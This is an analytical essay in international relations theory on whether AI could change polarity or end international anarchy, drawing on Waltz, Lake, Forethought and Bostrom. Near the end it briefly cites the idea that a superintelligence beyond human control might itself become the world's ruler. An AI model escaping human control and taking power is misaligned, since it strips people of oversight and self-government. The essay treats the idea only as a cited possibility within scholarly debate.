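One claimed difference is that AI adds directly to economic capability, whereas nuclear weapons greatly increased states' destructive power but did little for their economic output. Dafoe describes AI as a general-purpose technology, one that feeds into many activities and prompts further inventions, as the steam engine and electricity did. Such technologies raise productivity across an economy and can shift wealth and power between countries. Dafoe also classes AI as strategic because it is essential to a country's military and industrial base. He thinks that possessing and using the mature form of such a technology is almost necessary for being a great power.

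AI has a much broader route to changing polarity than nuclear weapons had, because it could make a state richer, and a richer state can buy more of almost everything that counts as capability. How quickly this might happen is uncertain. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of the experts saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

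Unlike nuclear weapons, AI could change which countries are strong. Earlier technologies such as steam power and electricity did this too, and Waltz's scheme can account for them. Rapid growth from AI would leave polarity unchanged if the existing great powers grew at similar rates and no other country caught up.

The other claimed difference concerns conquest. Waltz believes nuclear powers can no longer gain significant power by conquering one another. Nuclear weapons have in this respect protected anarchy, because they make it too dangerous for any state to impose its rule on a rival that has them. As Waltz himself says, this protection depends on no state acquiring the means to disarm the others in a first strike.

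AI might remove that condition. If it did, its effect on anarchy would be the opposite of the bomb's. Rendall and colleagues think that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could move international relations from anarchy to hierarchy. But they also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

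If Fearon is wrong, this difference matters more for the structure than the economic one, because it bears on the ordering principle as well as the number of great powers. But a state able to conquer a rival does not necessarily rule it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not bring the Soviet Union under its authority. This is weak evidence about AI, because the early American arsenal was small and could not have disarmed a country of that size, though it illustrates how Waltz's test would apply. A state that could disarm all its rivals would already have changed the distribution of capabilities, but anarchy would end only if those rivals came under its command.

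## Which AI-driven shifts of power would change the structure?

AI could change the distribution of capabilities by making some countries grow faster than others, even if it gave no one the means to disarm a nuclear rival. But countries always grow at different rates, and most of these differences don't change the structure. To tell which shifts would change it, we need to work out which states are great powers before and after, and Waltz has a view on how to do that.

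### How Waltz ranks states

In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz ranks states by their population and territory, resources, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence, taken together rather than one at a time, because a state uses its strengths in combination. In its last years the Soviet Union had a vast army, but its economy was failing and its government was losing control of the country. Lind (2024) finds in *Back to Bipolarity* that Japan and Germany, by contrast, have the economic capabilities of a great power but seem unlikely to build the armed forces of one.

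Waltz gives no formula for weighting the different kinds of capability. He admits that states' capabilities are hard to compare and that the importance of each kind changes over time. He thinks this matters little in practice, because people have mostly agreed on who the great powers of a period were, and common sense can identify them. That was easier to believe in 1979, when two countries were far more powerful than the rest.

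The distribution of capabilities is a property of the system, not of any one state. A state can therefore lose its place among the great powers even as it grows richer and better armed, if another state gains much more.

### An invented example

Suppose that A and B are the two great powers of a bipolar system, with combined capability scores of 40 and 38, and that C is a regional power with a score of 12. AI then raises A's score by 30% a year, while B's and C's rise by 5%. After five years A has 40 × 1.3⁵, or about 149, and B has 38 × 1.05⁵, or about 48. A now has about 3.1 times B's capability, even though B is 28% stronger than before.

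The result depends on who gets the fast growth:

| | Start | Only A grows fast | A and B grow fast | Only C grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 149 | 149 | 51 |
| B | 38 | 48 | 141 | 48 |
| C | 12 | 15 | 15 | 45 |

If A and B both grow at 30%, C falls far behind, but there are still two great powers. If only C grows that fast, it almost catches up with A and B, and the system may well have three.

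The growth rate is deliberately extreme. In an older report, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, called annual growth of 30% "wholly unprecedented" and judged explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain.

The case where only A grows fast is hard to judge, because Waltz gives no ratio at which B stops being a great power. The judgment has to depend on whether B can still challenge A.

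Lind's article supplies a benchmark for great-power status, which Waltz's book lacks. She takes an agreed list of the great powers between 1820 and 1990, checks which common measures of power fit it, and derives thresholds that a state has to pass to count as one. The great powers were very unequal. Many had only a quarter or a third of the leading state's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. The Soviet economy peaked at about 44% of the American one, but the Soviet Union kept the United States in an intense rivalry for decades.

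If the invented scores track GDP, B's GDP is 33% of A's after five years, which is within Lind's historical range. It would fall below a quarter of A's in the seventh year. So on this benchmark, the system could remain bipolar even with a three-to-one lead.

But C began with 30% of A's score, nearly the same fraction that B has at the end, and the example treats C as a regional power. The ratio can't settle both cases. Something else must separate them, such as a nuclear arsenal that could survive an attack, or forces able to contest A's influence abroad. Lind also looks at more than GDP. She finds India and Russia close to the economic threshold but far below the military spending threshold, so she counts neither as a great power.

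Waltz was inconsistent about Russia. In 1993, in *The Emerging Structure of International Politics*, he argued that bipolarity endured in an altered state because Russia could still take care of itself and no new great powers had emerged. In his 2000 article, he wrote that the system had become unipolar when the Soviet Union disappeared. His standard seems to have changed from whether Russia could take care of itself to whether it could hold the United States in check.

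The later standard is better, because even North Korea might meet the earlier one. Under the later standard, B's rank in the example depends on what A's growth consists of. If A's AI can find B's submarines and break into its command networks, B may be unable to challenge A even with a third of A's capability. If A has mostly become better at producing films and medicines, B could remain a serious rival with less than a third.

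### Sorting the cases

**A wider lead among the same great powers** does not change polarity. The United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union economically throughout the Cold War, yet the system was bipolar. On that precedent, AI could give one of two great powers an economy more than twice the size of the other's without changing the structure. The weaker state might lose disputes it would once have won, but this is a change in bargaining between two states that still have to reckon with each other.

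If the second power fell so far behind that it could no longer challenge the first, the system would become unipolar. Waltz's 1979 book mainly compares bipolar and multipolar systems, and he seriously considered unipolarity only after the Soviet collapse. In his scheme, unipolarity is a distribution of capabilities, like bipolarity and multipolarity, and it leaves anarchy in place. Whether a dominant state could come to rule the others is a separate question.

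In Waltz's view, a change to unipolarity should affect behaviour because the two superpowers had constrained each other, whereas nobody constrains a lone great power. Its foreign policy can become "capricious" because it has no major threat to respond to. Waltz quotes General Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying he was running out of enemies and was "down to Castro and Kim Il Sung". By contrast, Lind reports William Wohlforth's argument that a dominant state deters challengers, and that when everyone can see who is strongest, war through miscalculation is less likely. Waltz considers unipolarity the least durable of the three distributions.

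AI could also add a great power, as when only C grows fast. A move from two great powers to three would be a structural change on any sensible reading of Waltz. India is an obvious candidate because it is already near Lind's economic threshold, but faster growth would not be enough unless its government turned much of the new wealth into military power.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it was months or years ahead in an intelligence explosion and other countries neither attacked it nor imposed a very severe trade embargo. The second condition is hard for a small nation to meet, because until its growth had paid for an army, it would depend on the restraint of stronger states that could see it was going to overtake them.

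**A lead in AI models alone** would not make a state a great power. Models are not on Waltz's list, though they could raise a state's score on several items if its firms and armed forces used them. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Every leading AI developer depends on those machines, which gives the Dutch government some influence, but with about 18 million people and a modest army, the Netherlands is not a great power. A small state with the world's best model would be in much the same position until it used the model to strengthen its other capabilities.

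### Could AI open gaps this large?

The usual precedent for an AI-driven shift of power is the Industrial Revolution. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) takes its title from the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world, and finds that some nations already have a clear lead in AI investment, performance and adoption. It also describes the Trump administration as laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance", so it is partly a statement of policy. Its three measures track AI itself, so a country could lead on all three without yet leading in national capability.

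The historical divergence was large. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) notes that income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. But this compares an early industrial country with a late one, and Mali was not a great power to begin with. Britain industrialised first among the great powers of the nineteenth century and gained an enormous economic lead, but Europe remained multipolar. France, Russia, Austria and Prussia could still fight major wars, and Germany later overtook Britain in several industries. The precedent supports the claim that a new technology can make nations very unequal, but gives much less support to the claim that the leader ends up as the only great power.

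*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, describes eight possible futures. A summary on Geopolitic.ro (2025) outlines three of them. In "Cold War 2", many actors develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", development is centralised and the United States gains power while others trail behind. In "The Corked Bottle", an AI system malfunctions on a large scale and the world halts development. These scenarios illustrate what might happen and are not evidence that it will.

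Which of them would change the structure depends on who is right about today's polarity:

- **Bipolar.** Lind (2025), in *The Multipolar Mirage*, calls the United States and China the world's only great powers. Her article of 2024 finds that China exceeds the Soviet Union at its peak on most measures.
- **Unipolar.** Brooks and Wohlforth (2023), in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, grant that the United States has become less dominant over the past twenty years but place it safely at the top of the "global power hierarchy". They mean a ranking, not hierarchy in Waltz's sense. *The End of the American Era*, a reply to them, agrees that the United States is the strongest country but argues that their own indicators point away from unipolarity.
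- **Multipolar.** The Stimson Center's *An American Strategy for a Multipolar World* quotes Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, who said in January 2025 that unipolarity had been "an anomaly" and that the world now had several great powers again.

If Lind is right that there are two great powers today, "The New '90s" would change the structure by pushing China out of the top rank, while "Cold War 2" would leave it unchanged. If Brooks and Wohlforth are right that there is only one, the structure would change under "Cold War 2" instead, because China would become a second great power. Anyone who predicts that AI will "make the world unipolar" is therefore also claiming that it isn't unipolar now.

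The most detailed case for an extreme gap is economic. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, considers whether the leading AI country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. Forethought calls the analysis speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force.

Two economies growing at the same constant rate keep the same relative size, so if the American economy is eight times the size of the British one today, it would still be eight times as large in a century. AGI might break this pattern because a country could use its output to build more AI and robots, which would produce more output to build still more. Forethought models this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's initial output, t is time and k is a constant that is the same for every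 country. In this model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so the larger economy always grows faster.

Even a small lead then becomes a large one. If A and B start at 40 and 38 and both follow the equation, A is about 1.5 times B's size when A has grown tenfold and more than six times B's size when it has grown a hundredfold. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only a period before physical limits slow growth. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

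Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest. Countries that trade freely grow somewhat like a single economy, and the United States produces only about a quarter of world output, so the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. It thinks the United States might reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and it estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. A 25% share cannot itself rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, from 1:3 to 8:3, would give the United States about 73%.

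No country is self-sufficient either. Chip-making, for example, relies on steps in many countries, and Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. It thinks a government might accept that loss for lasting dominance, especially if output were doubling every year or faster, or might avoid most of the loss by decoupling gradually. This argument seems hasty, because a government would have to impose the loss on its own firms and voters before it could know whether the growth would come.

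Forethought is most concerned about the spread of technology, because followers can copy what a leader had to invent. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing methods, and the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. American AI firms would also spread the technology themselves. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so these firms would make money by, for instance, teaching German workers in German factories to build new robots, and the robots would then be in Germany. Stopping this would take a large, well-coordinated government effort against the interests of American business. The LessWrong commenter expects less leakage, arguing that once AI systems do all the sensitive research, no humans will know the secrets or be able to spy on them. That may be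 true of research, but customers could still learn how a robot works by taking it apart.

Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country, whether the United States or China, could probably outgrow the rest only if it made such an effort, and it is unsure whether any country would. It thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies, who already produce more than half of world output, would together extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

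Waltz would not count that coalition as a single great power, because its members could still leave. They might also have reason to distrust one another. Forethought points out that if 51 of 100 equal economies could band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to their partners, though it thinks a shared ideology might hold the coalition together. If China did fall out of the top rank, the number of great powers would depend on how the coalition had divided its gains. The system would be unipolar if most of the growth went to the United States, but it would have more than one great power, all of them allies, if Japan or Germany had grown enough and decided to arm.

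## Would one state's dominance through AI end anarchy?

If AI left one state as the only great power, the system would still be anarchic in Waltz's terms unless that state also gained authority over the others. A dominant state could stop at several points between being the strongest and having that authority, though writers on AI often skip over them.

### What hierarchy requires

Waltz distinguishes politics within states from politics between them by who is responsible for dealing with violence, not by how much violence there is. In *Theory of International Politics* he cites Stalin's purges and China's Taiping Rebellion, which may have killed 20 million people, to show that violence within a country can be worse than war between countries. No government has a monopoly on force, because criminals and rebels use it everywhere. But an effective government has a monopoly on *legitimate* force,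 by which Waltz means that it maintains public agents to prevent and counter private violence. Citizens therefore don't have to prepare to defend themselves.

Hierarchy in this sense involves a ruler who is entitled to command and subjects who can leave their defence to public agents. A shopkeeper who is robbed can call the police, whose job is to respond. By contrast, no state was obliged to defend Kuwait when Iraq invaded it in 1990. A coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out, but each member had decided for itself whether to help.

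Superior strength does not entitle anyone to command. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point in *The Concept of Law* (1961) with the example of a gunman who demands money. The victim is obliged to pay, in that he has little choice, but he lacks a taxpayer's obligation to pay. Waltz suspects that most apparent authority between states is like the gunman's, and writes that it is barely one step removed from the capability behind it.

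Ruggie shows what this leaves out by comparing Waltz with Immanuel Wallerstein, a sociologist who explained world politics by unequal exchange between rich and poor regions. For Waltz, the critical feature is the "horizontal organization of authority relations", however unequal the exchange. If every country had to buy its AI from one supplier at ruinous prices, the world would be very unequal, but the supplier's government would have no right to command the buyers.

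Waltz recognises that domination could threaten anarchy. He says that one state's use of force against another endangers only some members of the international system, unless it is part of a drive toward world hegemony. He does not say exactly when such a drive would have succeeded.

### Six cases of dominance

The answer depends on what the leading state, A, does with its lead. The table covers only cases in which A does the same thing to every other state.

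| What A does | Ordering principle on Waltz's criterion |
|---|---|
| Holds a decisive strategic advantage without using it | Anarchy |
| Forces others to give way on particular issues | Anarchy |
| Bans rival AI programmes and enforces the ban | Anarchy, but contestable |
| Disarms all other states | Contestable |
| Administers and protects the others | Hierarchy |
| Annexes them | Hierarchy |

**An unused advantage** leaves anarchy in place because A gives no orders. The other states still depend on self-help, even if nothing they do could save them from A, because no one else has taken over the job of protecting them. Weak states have often been in this position. Luxembourg had only a few hundred soldiers in 1914 and could not have stopped the German army that invaded it, yet Germany was not Luxembourg's government before the invasion.

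**Coercion on particular issues** makes other states obey A, but only on those issues and only while the threat lasts. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States withheld financial help that Britain needed to defend the pound, and Britain withdrew its troops from Egypt. A decade later, President Johnson wanted British troops in Vietnam, but Harold Wilson's government refused to send any. American pressure had worked in one dispute without creating a general duty to obey. AI might let A win every dispute it cared about. Independence would then be worth much less to the other states, but they would still decide everything else for themselves.

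**A standing ban on rival AI programmes** is harder to classify. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) surveys expert opinion and describes a "dominance doctrine", whose adherents expect the first state with sufficiently advanced AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They think this state could make its position permanent by using threats or military action to stop all other AI programmes. Unlike pressure in a single dispute, the ban would be a general rule. The leading state would announce it in advance, inspect data centres and punish violations, which is much of what a domestic regulator does.

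Yet states have lived under rules like this before and remained states. After the First World War, the victors limited Germany's army to 100,000 men, banned it from having an air force and kept inspectors in the country until 1927. Germany still ran its own affairs, and in 1935 Hitler openly repudiated the limits. A ban on AI would similarly leave most decisions to the states under it. If C invaded B with tanks, the ban would not require A to intervene, so B would still have to provide for its own defence. This favours classifying the system as an anarchy with a hierarchic element.

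The best reason for doubt is that AI may not remain one technology among many. If armies came to depend on AI as completely as they now depend on electricity, a state without advanced AI could not defend itself against a state that had it. The ban would then come close to general disarmament, even if A called it something else.

**Disarmament of all other states** takes away their means of self-help without giving them another source of protection. Rome partly disarmed Carthage in 201 BC, taking all but ten of its warships and forbidding it to wage war, even in Africa, without Roman permission. Carthage's neighbour Numidia then seized Carthaginian land, and when Carthage appealed to Rome, Rome mostly sided with Numidia. The Carthaginians eventually fought back, and Rome treated this as grounds for war and destroyed the city.

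Carthage had to obey Rome on whether to go to war, the most important question a state faces, but it couldn't rely on Rome for protection. Waltz associates both obedience and protection with hierarchy, and only obedience was present, so this case is contestable on his own terms. It may also be unstable, because disarmed states would still have quarrels and some would improvise weapons. A would have to let them fight or stop them, and if it regularly stopped them, it would be acting as their police.

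Anarchy clearly ends with **administration and protection**, when A makes rules for the other states, settles their disputes and prevents them from attacking one another. The other states may keep their own flags, rulers and tax systems. In British India, more than 500 princely states did so while Britain controlled their defence and foreign relations. The princely states were not "like units" in Waltz's sense, because they no longer decided how to protect themselves.

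Unlike a member of an ordinary alliance, the protected state can't leave. Japan relies heavily on American protection, but under a treaty that either country can end with a year's notice. If Washington were entitled to refuse Japan's notice, and could enforce the refusal, the relationship would be hierarchic.

A state could end anarchy without annexing the others. If state A administered the other states, hierarchy would replace anarchy while those states still existed. If A annexed them all, there would be no international system left to classify, only A's domestic politics.

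The number of states A rules matters as much as how closely it rules them. In 1968 the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia and afterwards claimed a right to intervene wherever socialism was under threat, which made Eastern Europe look much like a hierarchy. But neither the Soviet Union nor the United States had a government above it. Similarly, if A annexed a dozen countries but one rival kept an independent nuclear force, the system as a whole would still be anarchic. A would end anarchy if it protected every state, even without annexing any, but annexing most states might not be enough.

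### Does the ruler have to be legitimate?

A could create a hierarchy by conquest even if the conquered did not accept its rule, because "legitimate" rule, in Waltz's sense, does not require popular consent. He treats Stalin's Soviet Union and Idi Amin's Uganda as domestic systems, and therefore as hierarchies, although he remarks that most Ugandans must have felt they were living in Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, where life is "nasty, brutish, and short".

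Ending anarchy might still require the dominant state to claim legitimacy. Waltz writes that governments use force in the name of right and justice, whereas states use it abroad for their own protection and advantage. But this requirement is easy to meet, because nearly every tyrant claims to rule by right. The dominant state could claim to be protecting humanity from dangerous AI, and that claim might be true.

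The organisation requirement is harder to meet. Unlike Hart's gunman, a tyrant has officials who apply standing rules and suppress private armies. As in Uganda, these officials may themselves be the main danger to the population, so "protection" in Waltz's criterion must mean protection from other subjects, not from the ruler. On this reading, a world under A's control could be hierarchic even if life in it were horrible.

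AI might make legitimacy in the ordinary sense even less necessary. Past tyrants needed many soldiers, police and clerks to carry out their orders, some of whom had to believe in the regime or at least benefit from it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI-driven surveillance might support an "unshakable totalitarian regime". If machines did most of the watching and enforcing, A could govern people even if almost all of them rejected its right to do so. Its rule would meet Waltz's criterion, though someone who thinks authority depends on acceptance would call it coercion.

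### Lake's account of authority in degrees

David Lake, an American political scientist, thinks authority depends on acceptance. In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), he treats it as a bargain in which a dominant state provides order and a subordinate state recognises its right to command on some matters. The relationship becomes more hierarchic as that right covers more matters. Lake accepts that the international system as a whole is anarchic, but he argues that some relationships within it are hierarchic. The United States, for example, might have considerable authority over the Dominican Republic and none over China.

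Lake measures security hierarchy partly by the presence of American troops and by whether a state has allies other than the United States. He measures economic hierarchy by dependence on American trade and by how closely a state's currency is tied to the dollar. He finds that more subordinate states spend less of their income on defence, as one would expect if they had partly handed responsibility for it to the United States.

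The finding does not settle the dispute with Waltz. Small states in an alliance may spend less on defense because they expect a large ally to protect them for its own reasons, and Waltz's theory can explain this free-riding without assuming that the ally has authority over them. Stationed troops are also ambiguous evidence, since they might be there to protect a willing partner or to intimidate a reluctant one. Lake concedes that coercion and authority are hard to distinguish in practice.

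If other states came to accept that A was entitled to ban dangerous AI, Lake would see a real but limited hierarchy, while Waltz would still see anarchy. If A imposed the ban on resentful governments, Lake would see much less authority. He is therefore more willing than Waltz to find hierarchy in partial control, but less willing to find it in control by force. At the extreme, if A administered a disarmed and hostile world, Waltz would have to call it a hierarchy by his criterion, whereas Lake would call it mostly coercion.

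### Are anarchy and hierarchy the right pair?

Donnelly makes a more radical objection. He tests Waltz's scheme on three simple anarchic systems: Hobbes's state of nature, forager societies that eat their food soon after getting it, and systems of great powers. The members of these systems relate to each other in very different ways. Some foragers live as rough equals, while in a great-power system states rank above other actors and great powers rank above ordinary states. Donnelly concludes that hierarchical superiority, rather than a lack of hierarchy, structures a great-power system.

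This is partly right. "Anarchy" means the absence of a government, so calling a system anarchic reveals little about how its units are arranged. The great powers have also claimed privileges that seem to go beyond strength. In 1839 they settled Belgium's borders and required the Belgians to give up territory, and today five states can veto enforcement by the United Nations Security Council.

Donnelly and Waltz disagree partly over what "hierarchy" means, since Donnelly counts superior rank and Waltz counts only command. A chess federation ranks its players, but the top player can't give the others orders. Belgium is a harder example for Waltz because the great powers did give it something like an order. Waltz could say that the powers were using their combined strength on one issue, much as the United States used its own strength at Suez, but they presented their decision as law.

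Waltz defends using only two types of structure, anarchy and hierarchy. He agrees that all societies are mixed, since governments contain competing offices and states set up organisations that limit what they do. But he argues that a mixture of two principles is not a third principle. More categories would describe the world more accurately but make the theory explain less, so he would add one only for a society that was neither anarchic nor hierarchic.

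Waltz applies this to China from the 1920s to the 1940s, which was nominally one country but looked more like several separate states. Its provinces were largely self-sufficient and depended little on the centre, so fighting in one hardly affected its neighbours. Waltz says that observers may disagree about when China fell into anarchy. He thinks a borderline case like this shows only that categories have borders, and that the classification still matters because we should expect different outcomes depending on which answer is correct.

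That suggests judging the contestable AI cases by what the weaker units do. In 1930 several Chinese warlords joined forces against Chiang Kai-shek, the head of the recognised national government, behaving like states facing an overly powerful neighbour. If governments under an AI ban pooled their resources, hid data centres and looked for allies against A, this would be evidence that they still lived under anarchy. If they took their disputes to A and cut their own armies because they trusted it to keep the peace, this would be evidence of hierarchy.

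The evidence would not always be clear, because provinces sometimes rebel against a government that everyone recognises, and frightened states may obey without trusting anyone. Waltz's two types, anarchy and hierarchy, are also a poor guide to how bad life under A would be, since a light ban and near-total disarmament could both count as anarchy. Lake's degrees of hierarchy are more useful for comparing those two cases.

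### What writers on AI would have to add

The most ambitious of the AI concepts is the **singleton**, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and could control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton is therefore much more than a state with an unused decisive strategic advantage. A state that taxed the whole world and decided every border would come close to meeting Waltz's criterion, and would meet it fully if it also policed violence among its subjects.

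But a singleton isn't necessarily a hierarchy. According to the EA Forum's entry on the term, a singleton could be a world government but need not be one, as long as humanity behaves roughly like a coherent agent. A set of effectively enforced global norms might qualify. If states enforced those norms on one another and nobody was entitled to command them, the result would be a singleton but still an anarchy in Waltz's sense.

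Bostrom also thinks the step from a decisive advantage to a singleton needs its own argument. In *Superintelligence*, he points out that human leaders might hold back because they dislike large gambles, are unsure of success or have trouble coordinating their own side. He thinks an AI with a decisive advantage might be less subject to these restraints. If a government controls the AI, though, anyone predicting that it will rule the world has to explain why it would want to.

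Some advocates of American leadership in AI clearly want less than an end to anarchy. Amadori and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who hopes that democracies could turn their lead into an "eternal 1991". The system became unipolar in 1991 but remained anarchic, so Amodei is describing a lasting distribution of capabilities, not a new ordering principle. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom they also quote, proposes that once the United States is sure to win, it should offer China and others a deal. They would accept limits on the spread of the technology in return for a share of its benefits and a guarantee of "noninterference in their affairs", which is close to the opposite of a claim to govern them.

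Rendall and colleagues doubt that events would go so smoothly. As they read Aschenbrenner, the United States would have to either intimidate China into accepting the safety regime or disarm it and overthrow its government. Intimidation would produce something like the standing ban, whereas overthrowing a government creates hierarchy only if the victor then rules or installs a lasting authority. Victors sometimes leave instead. The United States occupied and governed Japan after 1945, but the occupation ended in 1952 and Japan regained its sovereignty.

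*Superintelligence Strategy* compares a country that alone possessed superintelligence with the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison makes it easy to overlook the difference between overpowering other states and governing them. Cortés and his many local allies took the Aztec capital in 1521, but Spain's rule over Mexico also required a colonial government, and the first viceroy arrived to lead it in 1535. Anyone who uses the comparison to predict a world hierarchy has to explain what institutions would let the dominant state govern the others.

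Tinnirello, in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, connects AI with global hegemony and thinks AI is very likely to be used for war. Offensive realism is the theory, associated with John Mearsheimer, that great powers try to gain as much power as they can because nobody above them guarantees their safety. The theory offers a motive for pursuing dominance through AI. But a hegemon in Mearsheimer's sense is a state so strong that it dominates all the others, so the result would be unipolarity, with one great power. For hegemony to become hierarchy, the dominant state would also have to take over the others' security, including settling conflicts in which it had no interest. A state that wanted only to be safe might prefer to keep the others weak and stay out of their conflicts.

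Tinnirello also discusses Bostrom's "common good principle", that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. A conqueror could use this principle to justify its rule, but the principle does not establish who is entitled to enforce it. A government could accept it and still deny, without contradiction, that the United States or China had any right to act as humanity's trustee.

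Rendall and colleagues, citing Tinnirello, claim that a decisive advantage could turn anarchy into hierarchy. This claim comes closest to Waltz's own vocabulary. It is defensible as a possibility, because a state able to disarm every rival would have removed the main obstacle to governing them. They add that a superintelligence beyond human control might become the ruler itself, which raises a separate question about what counts as a unit. To show that the state *would* end anarchy, they would need to explain why it would go beyond stopping rival AI programmes and rule other states permanently, and through what institutions.

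## Could other states prevent one state's dominance through AI?

Other states could probably stop a state that leads in AI from ruling them as long as they kept nuclear forces able to survive an attack. It would be harder to stop the leader from becoming the only great power, because the others can lose that status without anyone attacking them. Their chances of preventing either outcome depend heavily on how long they have to respond, and Waltz's theory includes little about timing.

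### How balancing works

Waltz argues in *Theory of International Politics* that balance-of-power politics requires only anarchy and units that want to survive. When one state grows much stronger, the others have reason to fear it, since no higher government will protect them. They can build up their own strength, which Waltz calls internal balancing, or ally with one another, which he calls external balancing. Bids for hegemony therefore tend to fail. Napoleon's France overpowered most of its neighbours and then lost to a coalition, as Germany did in 1945.

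Weaker states could join the strongest one instead, which Waltz calls bandwagoning. Politicians who lose a contest to lead their party often bandwagon, because they can share in the winner's success and losing doesn't endanger them. States have more to fear from a winner, so Waltz expects them to prefer the weaker side if it is strong enough to have a chance.

Waltz predicts that a balance will form again after something upsets it, but not when. In his 2000 article, he conceded that the emergence of a new balance seemed slow to people living at the time, though he thought it would look very quick to historians. The 2006 article *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* agreed that no new great power had yet arisen to offset the United States. But it argued that other scholars were wrong to infer that nobody was balancing, since states can try to restore a balance before they succeed. China's later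 rise fits Waltz's expectation, although China also had strong domestic reasons to get rich.

Waltz predicts that other states will balance against a leading power but not how soon, which is little reassurance to a government whose rival is advancing quickly. To defeat balancing, an AI leader would have to extend its lead faster than the others could arm, ally, copy its methods or attack its AI programme. If the leader needed two years to do this and the others needed five to respond effectively, they could try to balance, as Waltz predicts, and still fail to prevent its dominance.

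### What happened in earlier systems

*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined whether balancing had prevented hegemony outside modern Europe. Scholars developed the theory to explain modern Europe, so European evidence cannot show that it holds everywhere, as Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth explain in the companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007). Its eight case studies include Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

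Kaufman and colleagues count a bipolar or multipolar system as balanced. They define hegemony as one unit's effective control over another's foreign policy, and they treat a system as mainly hierarchic if a single unit dominates most of it politically and militarily. Their standard for hierarchy is looser than Waltz's, since a state can lose control of its foreign policy and still govern and defend itself. They count an action as balancing only if it aims to check a potential hegemon over the whole system, so a king who joins the strongest state against a local enemy is bandwagoning.

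In these cases, the outcome "over and over again" was hegemony. The book offers several possible reasons:

- Everyone gains if someone stops the rising state, so each government is tempted to leave the cost to others.
- Governments may not recognise the main threat in time. If several states want hegemony, weakening one may help another.
- The rising state can buy off its opponents one at a time.
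- Rivals may fail to copy its reforms because powerful people at home would lose by them.
- If conquered land supplies taxes and soldiers, each conquest makes the next one easier.

In ancient China, the state of Qin combined domestic reform with diplomacy to overcome the states allied against it. In the fourth century BC, it began reforms that let it tax and conscript its people more effectively. Its rivals formed alliances against it, but Qin split them with bribes and separate deals, and it conquered the last rival in 221 BC.

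The book also considers possible obstacles to hegemony. People attached to a local identity may resist foreign rule more fiercely, and new powers may enter from the edge of the system, as Russia and the United States did when European states threatened to dominate Europe.

In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Daniel Nexon summarises his review of four books on the theory. He concludes that the evidence rules out strong versions of it. A weak version might be defensible, but only if it separates the mechanism Waltz describes from his predictions about the outcome. That seems right, since states often balance but may do too little or start too late.

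The eight cases are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate the probability that an AI leader would succeed. They do show that a leader can succeed without great speed. Qin's rivals failed to stop it even though more than a century passed between its reforms and its final conquest, and an AI leader's rivals might have far less time.

Two other differences have opposite effects on a state's chance of dominance. Qin's rivals could do little to punish a conqueror once their armies had lost, whereas a modern nuclear power could destroy the conqueror's cities. But the modern system already covers the globe, so there is no great power outside it that could intervene.

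### How long does a lead last?

The best AI models have usually had only a short lead over others. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by about three months on average.

Epoch's estimate compares models, not states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a nation's power will depend both on how capable its AI systems are and on how many chips it has to run them. If two countries had the same model, one with a tenth of the other's chips would have far fewer artificial workers. Having ten times as many chips might let a country do much more with AI than its rival, even if its model were slightly worse.

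A short lead today might also become a long one if AI speeds up AI research. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents have become crucial to AI engineering. They quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling AI without agreeing to slow down. But they also call the future of AI capabilities highly uncertain and cite the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues against an intelligence explosion.

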